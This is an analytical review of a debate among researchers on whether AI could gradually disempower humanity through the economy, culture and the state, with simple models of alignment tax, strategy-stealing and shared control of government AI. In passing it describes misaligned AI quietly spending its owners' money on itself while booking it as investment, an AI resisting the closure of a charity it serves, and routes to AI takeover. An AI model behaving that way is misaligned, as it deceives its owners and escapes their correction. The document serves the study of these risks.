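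This is the best answer to Roger's question about shareholders. Suppose an AI-run company spends its revenue on new data centres every year. The accounts record this as investment, and the reported value of the shareholders' company keeps rising. But if the data centres mostly run whatever the company's AI systems prefer to run, the money has paid for AI consumption. In the economy with an income of 100, suppose companies spend 40 of people's 70 on such data centres. On paper people still have 85, but they decide what happens to only 45 of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which almost all economic activity goes towards computing infrastructure and calculations that have no relevance to people.

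This answer is only partial, because an AI that quietly spends its owners' money on itself is not intent-aligned. Shareholders with honest advisers could find out and replace the management. The scenario therefore depends on mild misalignment persisting, which Davidson doubts, although misalignment recorded in the accounts as investment would be harder to notice than most.

### Property that depends on the state

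Kulveit summed up the economic objection as the belief that everyone owns index funds and the state taxes AI. He doubted that people could keep a proportional share of the economy during radical technological change, and cited the blogger Beren's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Beren was responding to the idea that people could live as rentiers, contributing little and collecting most of the surplus because they own the capital. Beren considers this possible, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but doesn't expect it by default in a competitive AI economy.

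Beren compares humanity in that position to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud used the English case in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they still missed most of the new wealth. This is good evidence that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee a share of the new one, but weaker evidence that everyone could lose, because the new wealth went to other people. For the analogy to support total disempowerment, AI systems would have to take the place of the factory owners, which requires property rights that Roger expects societies to withhold. Davidson also expects owners to have help the aristocrats lacked, since AI could invest for them much as venture capitalists now do for their clients. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*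 even uses Beren's comparison to illustrate a peaceful transition in which people and AI systems come to share power.

Kulveit's other objection was that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so the state becomes more "load-bearing" once nobody earns wages. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state today. Somebody replied on Kulveit's behalf that people who can still earn wages can recover from a theft. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, and it explains why the state would matter more even if it behaved no worse than it does now. In the example of 100 people, the reply applies most strongly to the ninety without property. The ten owners have more ways to influence the government, so the reply mostly supports the prediction of power concentration.

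Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, reach a similar view of the people most at risk. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. They warn that people who enter the transition with little savings might be unable to support themselves afterwards. They compare proposals for redistributing the gains but set aside how the state would raise the revenue.

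Davidson suggests a way to make people less dependent on payments that a government must renew every year. The state could use AI taxes to give everyone some money, require them by law to invest it, and allow them to spend only the interest. A single round of redistribution would provide a permanent income. This would help against neglect, because a government would have to confiscate millions of accounts instead of just letting a benefit shrink. It would not help much against a government determined to take the money, because the accounts would depend on the same courts and police as other property.

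Ownership can also lose its value without anyone confiscating anything. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the King's name although he now has little say in how it is used. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that as convincing fake text becomes easier to produce, owners may find it harder to prove what they own or to check that they are receiving everything they are entitled to. A large investor could pay for good verification, while someone with a few thousand dollars in a fund would have to trust the fund.

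### Who can buy the winning companies

Even if property rights hold, most people may not be able to buy what becomes valuable. The person answering for Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI's advice. This person attributed the problem to consumer protection laws and to regulation that discourages companies from going public, and gave it as an example of people missing out on new wealth without any misaligned AI.

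The claim dates from 2025 and concerned companies that had not listed their shares, so the barrier would disappear for any that later went public. Ordinary investors could already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, which build their own models, and in Nvidia, which sells AI chips, so they were shut out of some of the biggest gains but not of the whole AI economy.

Another participant pointed out that this example is a weak argument against Davidson because the restrictions apply to AI systems at least as strongly as to people, so they can't explain why AI would gain on humans. The person answering for Kulveit replied that AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage. The other participant still didn't see why these systems would outgrow people who had the same access and AI help of their own. Davidson concluded, correctly on the evidence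 offered, that the restrictions favour people who are legally allowed to invest in the best opportunities, at the expense of other people and of AI.

Equal access wouldn't spread wealth around either. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises another writer's argument about this. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich through a career or a business. If everybody also has equally good AI investment advisers, everybody earns the same rate of return. A family that starts with $10,000 and one that starts with $10 million might both become a hundred times richer, making both rich by today's standards, but the second would always have a thousand times as much as the first.

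### Whether culture follows money

Davidson extends the economic argument to culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but if people have most of the money, they decide what sells. He admits that AI could exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects people who fall for this to do visibly badly and lose status and influence, and others, including later generations, to copy those who visibly do well by choosing things that help them flourish. He grants the paper's point that an ideology in favour of human extinction would outlive its followers if AI kept producing it, but he expects it to find few buyers because people have a strong instinct to stay alive.

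Kulveit replied that this treats what people want as fixed, when culture largely determines it. He claimed that anonymous political accounts on Twitter, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. He also argued that wealth doesn't protect people from harmful ideas, since Musk, the richest person in the world, often holds ideas that are bad for him. Davidson thought that such ideas had generally reduced Musk's influence, which is the correction he had predicted. He added that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and so would still control what shapes their preferences.

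The reply on Kulveit's behalf used clickbait as an example. People already make it because it is profitable, though they know it does readers no good, and companies with better AI would compete to make more of it. Human ownership doesn't protect the audience if the owner profits from the audience's bad habits. But the owner still gains money and influence, so the example again points to a few people having power over many.

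Davidson's correction works best on ideas that visibly harm the people who hold them. Someone who spends all day scrolling becomes a warning to others. But an idea can also make its holder richer while reducing what people control as a group. A business owner who comes to believe that human oversight is old-fashioned may hand everything to AI, outperform her rivals and attract imitators. In his best case for the other side, Davidson himself describes people adopting short-term thinking, or successionism, the view that AI ought to replace humanity, because these beliefs justify whatever makes them money. Krueger considered the spread of such beliefs the most worrying form of the problem, ahead of any failure to pay people an income. People who held them would gain status and wealth, so others would adopt the beliefs by copying successful people.

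One commenter defended the sceptics' view with an example from the French court. Louis XVI's courtiers read Voltaire, who attacked their privileges, because few writers on their own side were as witty. The commenter argued that AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups friendly to humanity paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing culture, their material might be nearly as engaging as the rest, and people could then choose what appealed to them. This is a good answer to the fear that the larger producer will drown out the smaller one. But if quality is equal, people choose according to their tastes, and Kulveit's point was that culture shapes taste. In the scenarios Davidson describes when arguing the other side, people choose AI that flatters them.

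Krueger also complained that Davidson had considered the economy in isolation, when the paper's main claim is that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. Davidson asked why the three wouldn't instead keep each other good, since they start out good. This is a fair question, because a feedback loop can reinforce good conditions as well as bad ones. Kulveit and colleagues think the loop turns bad once people are no longer useful. Davidson thinks people's wealth would keep it good, so the outcome again depends on whether people keep their property.

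### Seizing power and drifting into it

Davidson finds the paper much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to a few. He distinguishes this from a coup because no one plans it. Elites let markets, competition and cultural change continue, and everyone else becomes powerless.

A coup might begin when a general orders an AI-run army to occupy the capital. A gradual loss of power could begin when a government gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies. Its ministers might then spend more time with those companies and less with voters, and let schools decline because the economy no longer needs graduates. Each election would change less than the one before. Nobody has to break a law or want this to happen. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI that replaces labour would make those who already have power more effective and harder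 to dislodge.

The two routes differ in whether anyone intends the result, not in speed. A president who spends ten years filling the courts with loyalists is seizing power slowly, while a manipulative AI product that spread in a few months could weaken millions of people's judgement without its maker wanting power over them. Intent also affects what might prevent the result. A law against misusing the army would restrain a general who wanted power, but would do nothing about a government that has stopped listening to its voters.

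Davidson worries more about coups than about gradual drift because coups concentrate power more extremely. The forum post *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces an assessment of the subject by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also suggests that power grabs may be the most important route to such concentration, since it is difficult for one person to end up in charge without one. But it leaves open whether it is best to prevent a power grab late, when it is recognisable, or early, when it looks like the gradual erosion of checks and balances. If early is better, people trying to prevent coups have a practical reason to study drift, even if they agree with Davidson that coups are worse.

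### Whether concentration is any comfort

None of the sceptics thinks power concentration would be good. Roger called the concentration he expects "scary" and asked for follow-up work on it, because he thought that part of the argument was more likely to be right. *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before, even if researchers solve alignment.

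A commenter replying to Roger put the chance of "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at around 40%. He put the chance of AI that schemes at 20%, and the chance that scheming leads to a direct takeover at about 10% after safety measures. Because the 40% covers both gradual disempowerment and power concentration, it doesn't indicate which is more likely. But his estimates show that someone can agree with Roger about who would end up with power and still think the problem deserves more attention than takeover.

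For the people who lose their influence, the difference between the two outcomes would depend on what the winners want. Davidson thinks that a society with advanced AI could very cheaply keep everyone now alive and let each person have up to eight children. Another commenter agreed that oligarchs could easily afford this, but expected them to prefer some alternative, such as moving everyone into computer simulations to save money or keeping only a recreation of humanity's best moments. The commenter offered no evidence that the rich would want such alternatives, but nobody else could stop them.

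Krueger doubts that even the winners would keep their power. He imagines a leader who accepts a bargain that gives him wealth and power for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain. Davidson objected that this must involve misalignment, because otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that represented his interests. Krueger disagreed, arguing that circumstances can force a leader to choose between power now and control later, and that an AI that does exactly what a short-sighted leader wants will help him choose power now. He added that when some leaders accept such bargains, others come under pressure to do the same, since anyone who loses power in the short term has none left later. The strength of that pressure depends on how severely competition punishes leaders who refuse.

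## Whether competition wears down human control once or continually

Refusing a bargain with AI ruins the leaders Krueger describes only if it keeps setting them back. A leader who falls behind at the start and then keeps pace will still hold most of what he had, but one who falls a little further behind every year will eventually hold almost nothing. Greenblatt and Krueger argued about this in the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and on this question they came closest to agreeing about what divides them.

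### Copying the rival's strategy

Greenblatt expects people to keep pace because of strategy-stealing, an idea from game theory. In a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts a player, such as noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a sure way to win. If he did, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible.

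Christiano applied the idea to AI in a 2019 post, *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*. The assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence, a group of people with equal resources and their own aligned AI can use an equivalent one. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If people form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the misaligned AI, each group should end up with as much influence as it does, so people keep 99% of the total.

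Christiano lists many ways this could fail. Most obviously, people may not know how to build aligned AI as capable as the misaligned kind. Misaligned AI could also threaten to kill people, who are more fragile than software and may have no equally frightening threat to make. People also want to live well now, so they will spend resources that a rival would invest. A commenter saw a more general problem behind several of these cases. An AI that respects what its user wants today can't always do what would serve her best in the long run, and she may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to let her AI copy it.

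Greenblatt used the assumption against the gradual disempowerment argument. People start with the capital and the influence. Once AI is very capable, it can represent each person cheaply and in detail, so people should keep about the share they started with, to the extent that they save rather than spend. This doesn't require cooperation. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they will vote against arrangements that take it away unless they make a huge mistake. He expects this kind of self-interest to keep some humans in control, but doesn't guarantee which ones.

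He expects the competition to cause harm. He mentions bribery, industry that boils the oceans with waste heat, and conflicts that he thinks could "pretty plausibly" kill more than half of humanity during a very fast transition. But bribery mostly moves power from some people to others, protecting people from the heat would cost fairly little, and even a war on that scale would not disempower everyone. He concedes that, in principle, people could all seek power and harm one another so much that each ends up with almost nothing and something non-human ends up with the rest, but he hasn't seen a plausible account of how that would happen if alignment were solved.

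### Krueger's two groups

Krueger replied with a simple model. Groups A and B each consist of people and their AI, and people are in charge of both at the start. A's people ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. B's people ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever group is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that A will survive but its people will no longer be in charge.

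In the original model, only one group survives, so even a tiny handicap is fatal. Greenblatt asked why both couldn't survive, and suggested looking at how much power B loses relative to A and whether the loss continues. He then rebuilt the model around two AI companies. Company A only wants AI systems descended from its own to have power. Company B wants its people to control as many resources as possible on average, and no longer insists on certainty. B is a random amount of time behind or ahead of A, up to three months either way.

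If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does while leaving the final say over resources to B's people. That costs B almost nothing, so it wins nearly half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt guesses that a month's delay might give B a 50% chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than one month, which covers two of the six months in the range, and the alignment work has to succeed:

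chance that B's people win and keep control = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of the 50% they would have had if alignment caused no delay. Without the delay, B wins half the races, so in this model the delay is worthwhile only if B would otherwise have had less than a one in three chance of aligning its AI.

Greenblatt calls the damage a one-time loss. He blames it on B's failure to align its AI and on A's indifference to human control, and he doesn't think "gradual disempowerment" describes either well. But if B had to accept the same threefold cut with each new generation of AI, its chance would fall from 1/6 to 1/18 and then to 1/54.

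His change from certainty to averages also makes B's task easier in a way that should worry B's people. Suppose a gamble triples B's power but carries a one in ten chance of losing control. On average it is a good bet, however often B has already taken it. But after 20 such bets, the chance that B's people are still in control is about 12%. So a group that maximises its expected power may keep taking the gambles on successor models that Krueger fears. Greenblatt's position depends on the odds improving, with AI that is actively trying to preserve human power making each later gamble safer.

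He said the crux was that Krueger believes in "a perpetual alignment tax", while he himself thinks "a one time tax gets you somewhere".

### How much the difference matters

Suppose two groups start out equal in size, and the one that keeps humans in charge grows more slowly by *d* a year. After *t* years, its size relative to its rival's is

ratio = e^(−dt)

and its share of the total is ratio / (1 + ratio). If *d* is 5%, the ratio after 50 years is e^(−2.5), or about 0.082, and the group has 7.6% of the total. A group that instead loses 20% of its size at the start, and then grows as fast as its rival, keeps 0.8/1.8 of the total, or 44%, for good. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *d*.

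| Years | Share if growth is 1 point lower each year | Share if growth is 5 points lower each year | Share after a one-time 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 38% | 44% |
| 50 | 38% | 7.6% | 44% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.7% | 44% |

For the first four and a half years, the group that loses 5% a year is better off than the group that lost 20% at once. Early experience could therefore make a perpetual loss look smaller than a one-time loss.

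Greenblatt's argument holds even if the tax fades gradually. If it began at 5% a year and halved every five years, the group would still end up with about 41%, because its yearly losses would have a finite total. Krueger's argument requires a tax that levels off above zero.

Faster growth for everyone doesn't help. If two groups start at the same size and one grows a tenth more slowly because it keeps humans in charge, it will be about half its rival's size by the time the rival has grown a thousandfold, whether that takes ten years or a hundred.

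### What could make the tax permanent

Some safety problems stay solved. *Safety tax functions* gives the example of fire-resistant materials, which also protect much larger buildings than those first considered. Computer security needs continued work because every advance in computing opens new ways to attack. The author measures the tax as spending on safety relative to spending on capability, and expects that for most dangerous technologies it will peak and then settle at a lower level. For AI, the author puts the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A low peak would help B in Greenblatt's race, but B's share after a century depends on the lasting level, which the essay does not estimate.

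Krueger gives reasons to think this level will be high. One is the burden of assurance, since checking each new model for alignment is more like computer security than fireproofing. He also thinks it will be "organizational suicide" to let people spend hours or weeks on a decision when AI can simulate their meeting in seconds. The faster AI becomes, the more a firm loses by waiting for a person to approve a decision.

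Greenblatt agrees that firms will stop waiting for human approval, but doesn't count this as a loss of control. "Handing off decision making to AIs is fine," he wrote, because what matters is who gets to spend the profits. In his view, a baker who lets an aligned agent run her shop keeps control without any competitive disadvantage. Krueger suspects that people like her will feel powerful without being so. Greenblatt's answer removes the delay of human approval but makes assurance more important, because an owner who no longer reviews decisions needs better grounds for trusting the AI that makes them.

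If an aligned model needs 10% more computing power to match the unaligned version, the alignment tax is 10%. There is little public evidence about the size of this tax, and most of it concerns training. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, an early model designed to follow instructions, the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing the original training material back in reversed most of the drop. Alignment training has sometimes raised scores instead, which makes the tax negative.

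*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the large alignment tax researchers used to predict looks increasingly unlikely. In a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing AI's capabilities and aligning it are mutually exclusive goals. The survey measures only opinion. Customers already pay for a chatbot that follows instructions, but they may not pay for checks on an AI whose work already looks good.

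The 2026 experiments on automated alignment research give mixed evidence about the size of the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues' agents repaired models without significantly damaging the models' other abilities, which suggests the tax is low wherever a good test exists. Anthropic's finding about teams of agents suggests a higher tax, since a firm that avoids the less aligned teams also gives up performance. Neither result shows how much a developer spends on supervising AI that does real work all day.

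A forum post, *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, argues that developers could keep safety spending low by reserving expensive measures for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much as usual, the total cost rises by 9%. If they cost a hundred times as much, it nearly doubles. This is a promising answer to takeover, provided developers can recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. It does much less about gradual disempowerment, which would happen through ordinary tasks in the other 99%, such as ordering flour, hiring staff and recommending videos.

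The reference entry *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing between getting people to pay the tax, by persuasion or agreement, and reducing it by making AI methods easier to align. A perpetual tax makes the first approach much harder, since persuading a company to pay it for one year would achieve little. The company would have to keep paying while its rivals didn't, or all of them would have to keep an agreement indefinitely.

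### The cost of supporting people

People who stay in charge have to eat, which puts them at a disadvantage against a rival made up only of AI. Greenblatt thinks this disadvantage is tiny. He says feeding everyone costs about 1% of GDP today, and that the share would fall as AI made the economy larger. He adds that getting energy for AI from other sources would be easier than converting food into it.

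Suppose two groups each start out earning 100 a year and reinvest everything, except that one first spends 1 a year on food. Its food bill stays at 1 while its income grows, so it ends up about 1% smaller than its rival and then falls no further behind in percentage terms. The yearly bill therefore has the same long-run effect as a one-time loss. In general, a fixed bill that takes a fraction *c* of a group's starting income eventually leaves the group at 1 − *c* times its rival's size.

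Another commenter objected that feeding people is a low bar, and that keeping them as comfortable as they are now would take closer to all of today's GDP. In the example, a group that spent its whole starting income on comfort would never grow. If it waited until its income had grown a hundredfold, the same comfort would take 1% of income. So Greenblatt is right about bare survival, and about comfort once the economy is much larger. But comfort would be expensive early on, when many people will just have lost their jobs.

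For competition to wear down human control only once, the cost of supporting people also has to stay fixed. If people always spend a tenth of their income while a rival reinvests everything, their growth rate is a tenth lower than the rival's every year. Rising prices could have a similar effect. One participant in the debate imagines monkeys who own forest land and index funds. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it, until even the monkeys with investments have to sell and then go broke paying rent. If AI-run industry competes for farmland and energy, the price of feeding people could rise along with the economy.

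The commenter who asked about comfort also thought the analysis should focus on individual companies. In their example, Company A spends $5,000 a month on one human employee and $5,000 on five AI workers, while Company B spends the same $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors put their money into B, which cuts its prices, buys more AI workers and drives A into bankruptcy, even if the AI in both companies is aligned.

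This is a good argument that people will lose their jobs, which Greenblatt didn't dispute. It doesn't show that people will lose control, because B's investors are people and B's profits belong to them. The commenter then raised a harder question for Greenblatt, whether a country that pays its citizens an income could fall behind one that spends everything on power. It could if the payments rise with national income, but if they stay modest and fixed, the country loses a little ground and then keeps up. Greenblatt said the typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring.

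### Owners in a fast-changing economy

Beren Millidge, who compared humanity to the landed aristocracy, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that rapid growth erodes the owners' position too. If the original owners lost 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they would have 0.99^n of it left after *n* rounds, or about half after 69. Millidge thinks that established owners capture less than half of new value. If their share halved in each round, it would drop below 1% after seven rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

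He argues that value leaks because new wealth takes unfamiliar forms, such as factories instead of farmland, or AI systems and computing power instead of today's companies. An index fund mostly holds established firms, while much of the growth goes to new ones. Some new firms also need little outside money. One industrialist, for example, bought a mill with a small loan and used its profits to buy the next.

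Owners also can't charge for value they don't understand. A landlord who knew farming could set the rent close to the most a tenant could pay, but he didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept the difference. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and Millidge expects that gap to widen when AI runs the company.

Millidge expects owners who invest well to become much richer while their share of the economy shrinks. When readers discussed the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the few families who kept their position, out of an 18th-century nobility of perhaps 3 to 4 million people. Even if the first reader is right, rich heirs with little power fit Millidge's prediction.

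The leak reduces humanity's total share only if AI systems can own what they gain, which Roger doesn't expect. Another reader applied strategy-stealing to Millidge's own comparison. If alignment is solved at a competitive price, owners with a given share of capital would also have that share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to making the owners richer. So the industrialist who knew what the factory would earn would be working for the landlord.

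*Capital in the 22nd Century* even suggests AI could make fortunes last longer. If people can control what their descendants do with an inheritance, or never die, the shocks that used to break up fortunes may disappear. Inequality among people would then grow extreme unless governments taxed capital heavily. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone should presume people will remain the main owners once AI systems and robots can multiply without limit.

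Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that act independently of people. He thinks people could keep control by preventing the emergence of AI populations that copy themselves, trade and earn enough to support themselves. He expects such agents to come from mistakes, from hostile people who build them deliberately, or from economic pressure to give AI a little more autonomy each time. Krueger's model describes this last route. Millidge proposes requiring human oversight by law, so that no firm gains by dropping it.

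## Whether AI would serve people or institutions

A law that requires human oversight protects people only if the government enforcing it still acts for them, and Kulveit doubts that it would. Greenblatt imagines AI systems that each serve a person. Kulveit replies that most AI will instead serve the companies and states that build and deploy it, which is the proponents' most distinctive answer to the sceptics.

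### Organisations as principals

In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit put the argument to Greenblatt in steps:

- Individuals develop and deploy little of the world's AI. Organisations do, and organisations tend to preserve themselves.
- Organisations serve people much less well than they appear to.
- AI that faithfully serves organisations is therefore likely to disempower people.
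- In some plausible futures, organisations keep their power for longer than people do.

Suppose the baker sells her shop to a chain with 400 branches, whose purchasing agent works towards the company's targets for cost and market share. The director wants to understand the business she runs, the staff want to keep their jobs, and the shareholders want dividends. The targets reflect the shareholders' wish fairly well and the others hardly at all. If the director asks for slower expansion so that she can follow what is happening, the slower expansion counts as a loss under the targets.

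The agent in Kulveit's scenario is intent-aligned, but with the company. Davidson's dilemma is that either the AI is misaligned or the people directing it keep their power. Kulveit's scenario avoids both outcomes if no person really directs the organisation, so his argument depends mostly on his claim about how organisations work.

Greenblatt partly agrees. He accepted that people would be in trouble if they literally aligned every AI to something like the mission of a non-profit. For example, an AI that answers to the written mission of a charity founded to cure a disease may treat closing the charity as a failure and campaign against it, even once the disease is gone. If the AI answers to the trustees instead, they can close the charity. Greenblatt doubts that anyone with power would choose to have AI answer to a mission. So he and Kulveit disagree more about whether people would build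 AI loyal to an organisation than about what it would do.

### How much leaders control

Kulveit thinks Greenblatt overestimates how much control individuals have even now. Kulveit says a chief executive or prime minister acts partly to serve the logic of the organisation, such as growing the company or maintaining the power of the state. They also avoid decisions that would egregiously harm the citizens or shareholders they nominally work for, pursue their own interests and respond to outside pressure. He calls the relationship between leader and organisation mutualistic, because the leader gets some of the power, status and money and in exchange "serves the local god".

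He says this bargaining is mostly unconscious. A minister who took office intending to shrink her department may end up defending its budget and sincerely believe that the facts changed her mind. On this view, AI would do the work that leaders now do for their organisations, but without the private doubts and loyalties that sometimes make leaders resist.

Krueger supports him on this. Greenblatt sees corruption and coordination failures as moving power between people, but Krueger replied that they also give power to bureaucracies and automated decision systems, which people had to obey and work around long before modern AI. A familiar example is a computer rejecting an application for no reason the clerk can explain. This shows only that a system can hold power over a clerk and an applicant, since someone senior could still scrap it.

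Neither Kulveit nor Krueger offered systematic evidence about how far organisations escape their leaders' control. Kulveit relied on what he had seen, while Roger observed, to the contrary, that companies mostly do serve their shareholders. Both sides might accept a point made by a participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, who noted that even terribly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. On this view, people already survive something like misaligned superintelligence, though only while the economy needs them.

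### Why leaders might refuse

Greenblatt's main reply relies again on self-interest. He called it "a crazily disempowering move" for people who run organisations to put an AI in charge and align it to a mission derived from their preferences, instead of keeping the final say. He expects nearly all of them to be too shrewd to do this. He thinks they will ask whether a new structure endangers them, and will at least want the AI running their organisation to be honest with them so that they can vote to change course.

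He also pointed out that a company's explicit purpose is to empower its shareholders, who gain nothing from being dead or powerless, and he thinks democratic governments have similar properties. If some organisations drifted from their intended purpose, others could take them to court. Even if a few took their resources for themselves, they would have only part of the world's resources.

This reply is strong if the loss of control comes as a proposal that a board can reject, but weaker if the board gives up control in small steps. A board that would never vote to let an AI run the company might approve automated hiring one year, automated contracts the next and automated budgets after that, each with good results. Greenblatt can answer that its members would ask where the series was leading. He said he couldn't believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before the organisations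 they run had deluded them.

Kulveit could reply that leaders have already absorbed their organisations' view of what counts as a danger, so it is too late for a clean "before". A director who measures her own success by the company's growth may not see losing her veto as a loss. If Kulveit is right, self-interest protects leaders less than Greenblatt expects, because they may be mistaken about their own interests. It is unclear whether honest AI advice would correct that mistake.

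Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, argues that alignment is enough for safety only if systemic effects don't cause a catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He says nuclear technology is already almost perfectly aligned, since it produces electricity or destroys cities as its users wish, and that the remaining danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. A commenter answered that AI far more capable than people would solve most coordination problems and change institutions within decades, so today's institutional difficulties are a poor guide. The nuclear example still shows that a technology's obedience to its users doesn't make an institution's choices safe, but it doesn't show that institutions escape their leaders' control, since presidents still decide whether to launch.

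### The fork over government AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe a state where AI drafts and interprets the laws, politicians take its advice on which laws to pass, and people keep sovereignty in name. Davidson thought this sounded good if the AI was well aligned. He found it reasonable that people might come to see human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk, and compared leaving decisions to humans with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

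Kulveit answered that Davidson had to say whom the AI was aligned with. If US government AI serves the government and the state in general, he expects that no human principal will have real power and that officials will rubber-stamp what the AI produces. If it serves a specific person, such as the president, the country has moved from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and the citizens to fight.

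Each remedy therefore seems to lead to the other problem. People who fear a dictator will want military AI to obey the law and the institution, not one person, but the more firmly it does so, the less any individual can redirect it. Greenblatt anticipated this argument when he asked Kulveit whether fear of human power grabs would lead people to align AI to institutions in the way the paper describes. He said he was sceptical for the same reasons as before.

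Davidson replied by asking what would make government AI loyal to the state rather than to its office-holders, and why the office-holders wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

The question about formal goals is hard to answer because those goals conflict. For example, a state has duties to protect its citizens and to respect their privacy, and it can often do more of one by doing less of the other. If the AI settles the balance by reading the law, citizens may do well, but officials will still be rubber-stamping its decisions. If it learns the balance from whatever an agency measures and rewards, it may behave like the police forces in Christiano's story, which reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Davidson's formal duties rule out a cruel state more convincingly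 than one in which people have little say, though he might not mind the latter if the AI governed well.

His question about office-holders is the better one. Kulveit's dilemma leaves out arrangements in which several people share the power to change the AI's goals, as legislators, judges and ministers share power now. Davidson suggested that everyone could have an AI representing their political interests, which would spread that power more widely.

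A simple model shows what sharing can achieve. Suppose nine officials each hold a key to the goals of the government's AI, and changing the goals takes some minimum number of keys. Each official has a 20% chance of joining an attempted power grab. If the AI's goals really do need correcting, each has a 60% chance of noticing and being willing to act. If the officials decide independently, the chance that at least *k* of the nine take part is

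P(k) = Σ C(9, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to 9

where *p* is 0.2 for the power grab and 0.6 for the correction. C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* officials out of nine.

| Keys needed | Chance that a power grab succeeds | Chance that a needed correction succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 26% | 97% |
| 5 | 2% | 73% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 23% |

With one key, the country is close to Kulveit's dictatorship. With seven, officials will usually fail to change the AI even when they should, so the country is close to his state without human principals. Five keys avoid most of both dangers. These probabilities are invented, but they show that reducing one danger increases the other and that a tolerable compromise is possible, like those that constitution writers have sought for centuries.

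The middle ground depends on officials who notice problems and are willing to act. If they come to share the outlook of the system they supervise, and each one's chance of acting falls from 60% to 30%, the chance that at least five will act falls from 73% to 10%. The officials' judgments may also not be independent, since they might all rely on the same AI for information. So the fork is not a strict dilemma, but if Kulveit's account of leaders is right, every arrangement in the table would still be worse at correction.

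Davidson also considered companies with no people in them that would have the legal right to own property, make profits and lobby the state. This is the closest case in the exchange to an organisation with no human principal. He agreed that training AI to make money in that position would create a bad incentive, and said he would want a human to ultimately own the company unless there was strong evidence of deep alignment.

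### What happened to kings

Kulveit argued that formal power in general can become empty, using the example of the British monarchy, in whose name taxes are collected. Duvenaud made the same comparison in his interview with Wiblin, asking how kings who began with absolute power became figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre.

A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Charles I defied Parliament, and his subjects rebelled and executed him. His son regained the throne on condition of accepting new limits. James II defied Parliament again and lost the throne to a king who agreed to give up most royal powers. Later, unpopular taxes drove the American colonies to a successful revolution, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. The commenter argued that British kings surrendered their remaining powers at Parliament's polite request only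 after these events, because they wanted to keep their castles and their lives. In the equivalent AI scenario, AI systems would seize some countries by force while the others gave in peacefully, which is much closer to takeover.

The history supports the commenter on how the kings lost power. But Kulveit was answering a narrower question, which was why anyone should expect formal power to keep translating into real power. The monarchy shows that an institution can keep formal power for centuries after losing real power, but it doesn't show that this can happen without anybody strong enough to force the change. Some group would have to do what Parliament did. Investors could do it without bloodshed by dismissing a chief executive who resisted automation, but investors are people, and they would be taking that power for themselves.

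Another commenter said the position of kings had changed. Medieval kings were absolute in name, but in practice they depended on rich landowners, who put up with them partly because a royal court could settle disputes between lords without much fighting. A king unpopular enough with the lords could lose his throne. When later kings gained something like the power they had always claimed, the old reason for having a king disappeared. This account fits the proponents' argument better than the story of executions does, because it makes an office's power depend on what other powerful people need from it. A president whose main use is to settle disputes might also lose real power if AI settled them faster, though in the medieval case the power belonged to the lords.

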